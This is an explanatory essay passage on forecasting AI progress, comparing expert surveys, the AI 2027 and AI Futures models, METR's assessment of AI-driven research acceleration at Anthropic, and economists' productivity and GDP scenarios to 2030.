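The panel has continued to underestimate AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports forecasts for the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the median forecast for the end of 2030. The benchmark's questions change over time, so later scores could be lower.

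Wording has also caused trouble in the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asked panellists what share of the panel would pick each description as the best match for 2030. The Institute first reported the answers as probabilities, including a 28% chance of slow progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticises that presentation, since a panellist could be certain that progress would be moderate and still expect 28% of the panel to pick slow. The Institute has since corrected its description.

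The same critique cites an extreme case from the Institute's earlier work. When members of the public gave the risk of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When they gave it as one chance in some number, with examples of rare events to compare, the answer was about one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. The way a question is asked probably affects AI specialists' forecasts of automation far less, because specialists are more used to probabilities and automation dates are less extreme than extinction risks. But the AI Impacts surveys show that it can still shift those forecasts by decades.

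The panel's forecasts about work can't be checked yet. Its median expert expects generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, up from about 4% in November 2024, a doubling roughly every three years. The Persuasion Tournament's question about the size of the labour force in rich countries also runs to 2030. An extrapolation of assisted hours would rest on only a few years of data, so it is no easier to trust than the panel's forecast.

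## Structured models of AI progress and automation

People who build structured models have to state every assumption as a number that others can change, whereas survey respondents rarely explain how they arrived at a date. One family of models starts from trends such as METR's time horizons and forecasts when AI will take over AI research. The other, built by economists, assumes a level of AI ability and calculates its effect on growth and jobs.

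### The model behind AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, largely by doing AI research. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests treating the scenario as roughly 80th percentile for speed, meaning there is about a one-in-five chance of AI progressing at least that quickly.

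The scenario came with a model for dating a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. One of its two methods extended METR's trend:

1. Start from the 80% time horizon of the best model in early 2025, about 15 minutes.
2. Decide what horizon a superhuman coder would need. One forecaster chose ten years of work and another chose six weeks.
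3. Extend the horizon until it reaches that level. The median doubling time was 4.5 months to begin with. Each forecaster gave about a 40% chance that it would stay constant and about a 40% chance that every doubling would take 10% less time than the last.
4. Add a few months for the system to become cheap, then shorten the whole period to allow for AI's help with research.

A computer ran these steps many times with randomly drawn values, which gave a range of dates.

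### A curve with a built-in end date

In mid-2025 a computational physicist went through the model's code and objected mainly to the shrinking doubling time. If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one is shorter by a fraction *α*, the horizon after *t* months is

*H* = *H*₀ × (1 − *αt*/*T*)^(ln 2 ÷ ln(1 − *α*))

With *T* at 4.5 and *α* at 0.1, the bracket reaches zero after 45 months and the horizon becomes infinite. The starting horizon hardly matters when the doubling time shrinks. Going from 15 minutes to ten working years takes 16.3 doublings, which last 73 months if the doubling time is constant and 37 if it shrinks. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, a horizon 60 billion times shorter, adds more than 13 years if the doubling time is constant but only eight months if it shrinks.

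The forecasters expected shorter doublings for several reasons. They thought that people need less extra skill to go from one-month to two-month tasks than from one-day to two-day tasks, and they pointed to the faster recent trend. The physicist doubted the first reason, because an amateur with a tutorial can often do a week's job, while a year's job takes experience. The faster recent trend supports any curve that bends upwards, and the forecasters hadn't explained why they chose this one. They had also fixed *α* at 10% in every run, although it was one of the numbers that mattered most.

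The forecasters had also argued that companies were releasing models sooner after training them. The physicist replied that this makes progress look faster than it is, because earlier models had been finished longer before their release. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, checked the critique for errors and agreed to drop that argument. He let *α* vary in an updated version of the model, but still disagreed with much of what the critique said about method.

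Enough time has passed to compare the curves with METR's later measurements. In the table, each curve starts at 15 minutes in February 2025 and excludes the extra allowance for AI's help with research.

| Curve | 80% time horizon in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| METR's long-run trend, doubling every 7 months | 1.6 hours |
| AI 2027, constant 4.5 months | 4.7 hours |
| AI 2027, each doubling 10% shorter | 9.2 hours |
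| METR's later estimate | About 7 to 10 hours |

The last row is the 80% horizon implied by METR's 50% horizon of about 40 hours. The curve the physicist liked least came closest. A constant doubling time of 3.6 months gives 9.7 hours, so this doesn't show that doublings are getting shorter. But the physicist also advised using the long-run doubling time instead of the recent one, which would have made the forecast much worse.

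### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the same group published a successor, the AI Futures Model, in which AI first automates coding and then "research taste", the judgement needed to pick good experiments. The horizon now grows with "effective compute" rather than calendar time. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by improvements in software, so a forecaster can use the model to explore what happens if the supply of chips slows down.

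The first milestone is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its date depends heavily on the doubling difficulty growth factor, which sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before. The older model used a fixed 10% for the same purpose. METR's notes on time horizons state that changing this parameter alone can move the date between 2028 and 2050, and that there is little data on it.

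The group revised its dates twice before the autumn of 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. If about ten doublings remained, the first change would bring the date forward by 15 months and the second by about six, which together is close to the size of the revision. The second change was a judgement he made because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

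By August the group had lost some confidence in the time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, said that relying on it had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows which horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They added other starting points and preferred "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. The simplest version of this method is a trend extrapolation with three inputs:

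months needed = *D* × log₂((target uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the target at 20 and the doubling time *D* at five months. These values put the target 21 months away, in May 2028. The weak point is his estimate of present uplift. Using 1.04, which he treated as a lower bound, moves the date to early 2030. Using 4, the speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in an April survey, moves it to autumn 2027. Programmers are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In METR's 2025 trial, developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

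The three forecasters used the same model and evidence in August, but weighted the methods differently and chose different parameter values.

| Forecaster | 10% chance of an automated coder by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

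All three dates assume that companies go as fast as they technically can. The medians are 26 months apart, and Lifland's range covers 43 years. A structured model makes it easier to find the source of such disagreements, but it doesn't resolve them.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Three months later, new evidence moved all three forecasters to 2027. METR's staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not surprise them.

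The published evidence is mostly a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI's own work caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

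Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of software progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and said it did so to avoid helping other developers.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI, which accounts for roughly 80% of the increase to 1.9 times the old pace. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. Other forecasters also underestimated the speed-up. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

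The group now thinks a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expects faster progress than the others, gave a superhuman AI researcher an even chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

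They reached 2027 by several routes, most of which are extrapolations.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace of AI progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
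| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The last method keeps only the model's simulated futures that match METR's results. Less than 4% of runs did so for the forecaster who expected the fastest progress, so the February date depends on parameter combinations that the group itself had thought very unlikely. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the model's dates moved later. The straight-line extrapolations don't depend on these unlikely combinations, but they rely on the same short record of fast progress.

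### Whether AI caused the speed-up

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that the blogger began in 2024 and added to after METR's report, offers a different explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Nobody credited AI coding assistants for that, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but had a similar one in late 2025. On this view the same training method produced both, and Anthropic simply got there later.

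Epoch AI found a similar pattern across the industry when it tested several curves on data held out from the fit. On three of four measures, the best predictions came from separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models. The line for reasoning models was roughly two to three times as steep.

METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. If a new training method caused the speed-up, progress should settle at the new pace, but if AI is speeding up its own development, the pace should keep rising. This difference affects the forecast date less than it might seem, because extrapolating the recent pace in a straight line already gives a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

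### OpenAI's pretraining data

A second piece of evidence comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A model's perplexity measures how unsure it is about what comes next, so a perplexity of 2 is like choosing between two equally likely options. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity. In November 2026 OpenAI published this figure for 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity was falling by about 2% a year and is now falling by about 14%.

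The steeper line covers less than a year, and a backlog of research may explain it. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If this explanation is right, extending the steeper line would overestimate later progress.

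Loss is also an incomplete proxy for ability. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls it an excellent research tool in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), but notes that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. A forecaster watching only loss would have missed the jump that reasoning models brought. The reverse seems to have happened in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss data break from their trend while two capability indices do not. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use longer outputs.

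### Feedback as a cause and as a parameter

The best argument for modelling the causes of AI progress is that AI may speed up AI research, and a line fitted to past progress leaves out this important feedback. Whether a causal model improves the forecast depends on how well anyone can measure the feedback's strength.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result to estimate how much faster software is improving. Effective compute grows through more computing power and better software. If each supplies half of the growth and computing power keeps its old pace, software has to improve three times as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. If software supplies two-thirds of the growth, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. She uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

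Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as time to think. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

software progress = √(labour × experiment compute)

Making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour if computing power stays the same. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research moves faster, so she raises the figure to about ten. Anthropic's staff report a speed-up of about twelve. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, instead uses Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and concludes only that the speed-up is more than two. His colleagues disagree about his assumptions, including that new code is as good as old code. These estimates are compatible, but a range from two to twelve is too wide to forecast a date reliably.

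Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He thinks the new evidence makes the first stage look much stronger than he had believed, but it changes his view of the second only slightly, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold researchers back later.

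Small errors in estimating the three stages can reverse the forecast. Suppose each improvement in AI leads to a further improvement *p* times as large, where *p* is the product of the three stages. If *p* is 0.8, the improvements shrink and their total approaches five times the first one. If *p* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Underestimating each stage by 10% would turn a true *p* of 1.06 into an estimate of about 0.8, so the model would forecast shrinking improvements when they would actually keep getting larger.

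Feedback therefore gives forecasters good reason to expect automation sooner than a simple trend line predicts, but a much weaker basis for estimating how much sooner. Even the start of the speed-up is in dispute. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July, when Anthropic thought they hadn't.

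### One formula, two economic forecasts

Economists ask what AI does to output once companies use it. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, and separately Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, forecast AI's effect on total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Like Leontief and Duchin, they worked up from tasks and industries, but they used a much shorter formula:

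productivity gain = share of GDP in exposed tasks × share of those worth automating × average cost saving × labour's share of value

MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets their inputs side by side.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Exposed tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
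| Labour's share, adjusted for exposure | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | About 10 |

Aghion and Bunel chose a higher value for every input, and these differences multiply to produce the tenfold gap. On a logarithmic scale, their estimate of exposure accounts for nearly half of the gap, and their estimate of how much is worth automating accounts for a third.

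Acemoglu's 23% comes from Svanberg and colleagues' estimate for computer vision, and is probably too low for language models that companies rent. The first screening in the MIT study of job tasks found that a language model might save time on 63% of tasks, close to Aghion and Bunel's 60%. But the 63% doesn't weight tasks by their contribution to GDP, and a language model would save only a little time on many of them.

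The formula and its inputs don't determine when the gain will arrive. Acemoglu assumed it would arrive over ten years, as did Aghion and Bunel. Spreading it over twenty would halve the yearly gain, and the slow adoption of telephones and electric motors suggests this is possible. The inputs also describe AI at one moment, so a forecaster who expects AI to improve has to raise them by hand.

### Three scenarios for 2030

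*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by letting AI automate a growing share of cognitive work between 2026 and 2030. Displaced workers have to look for jobs in other occupations, so the model also gives unemployment figures. Anthropic's research institute published the paper in September 2026. The table combines the inputs and productivity gains that the MIT Stone Center lists with the GDP figures in *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026).

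| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks affected | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of cases where AI is in use | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Fall in cost per case | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Productivity gain over six years | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| GDP, January 2030 | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
| GDP compared with no AI ($33.6 trillion) | +1.6% | +8% | +32% |

The modest scenario has almost the same inputs as Acemoglu's forecast, but its gain over six years is slightly larger than the one he expected over ten. It adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030 and a tenth of a percentage point to unemployment. In the substantial scenario, employment in cognitive work falls by 4%. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15% a year. Labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one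 in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

These scenarios illustrate what would follow from different paths of AI ability, and the economists don't forecast which path AI will take. The median answer in a survey of American adults was close to the substantial scenario, though opinions varied widely. Anyone who wants a date still has to get the path from another source, such as a trend line or the AI Futures Model.

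The two families of model can also give different results without either being wrong. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI is doing only about half of cognitive work in 2030. Both could happen, because the first is about what AI can do and the second is about how much it is used.

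### The record so far

AI 2027 is the easiest of these forecasts to score because it made many dated predictions. *Checking in on AI-2027* found that nearly all of its predictions for August 2025 had come true by the end of September, about a month late. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They later raised this estimate to 75%, and in August to between 70% and 90%.

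If progress runs at 65% of the predicted pace, an event forecast to happen in 12 months takes about 18, an error of just over half the lead time. At 75% of the pace, the error is a third. Errors of this size are typical for extrapolations of technology costs. The pace estimate depends on how the forecasters combine their predictions. In February, averaging by category gave the headline figure of 65%, while averaging individual predictions gave 75%. The forecasters also graded their own predictions. The scenario was meant to be faster than four-fifths of possible futures, so progress should usually be slower than the scenario even if the model is right, and slower progress is weak evidence against the model.

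In February, the speed-up that AI gives researchers was only 17% of the predicted figure, making it the scenario's least accurate prediction. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report that this speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. The change within nine months reflects both uncertain measurements and fast progress.

Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. His median for an intelligence explosion was 2028 when AI 2027 came out. By December 2025, he didn't expect even an automated coder until late 2029, but by August 2026 he had moved that date up to November 2027. The AI Futures Model has had one clear test, METR's assessment, and had assigned the result a probability below 4%. One surprise isn't enough to judge the model's calibration, and if the true overall speed-up is 1.3 times, which METR considers possible, there was hardly a surprise.

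The economic forecasts can't be scored yet. Acemoglu's gain amounts to 0.07 percentage points a year, which would be too small to detect in statistics that often move by a full point from one year to the next. Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points a year should show up eventually, but would take several years to separate from ordinary variation. The extreme scenario will be the quickest to test. In it, GDP grows by an average of about 9% a year from January 2026 to January 2030, so a couple of years of normal growth would rule it out.
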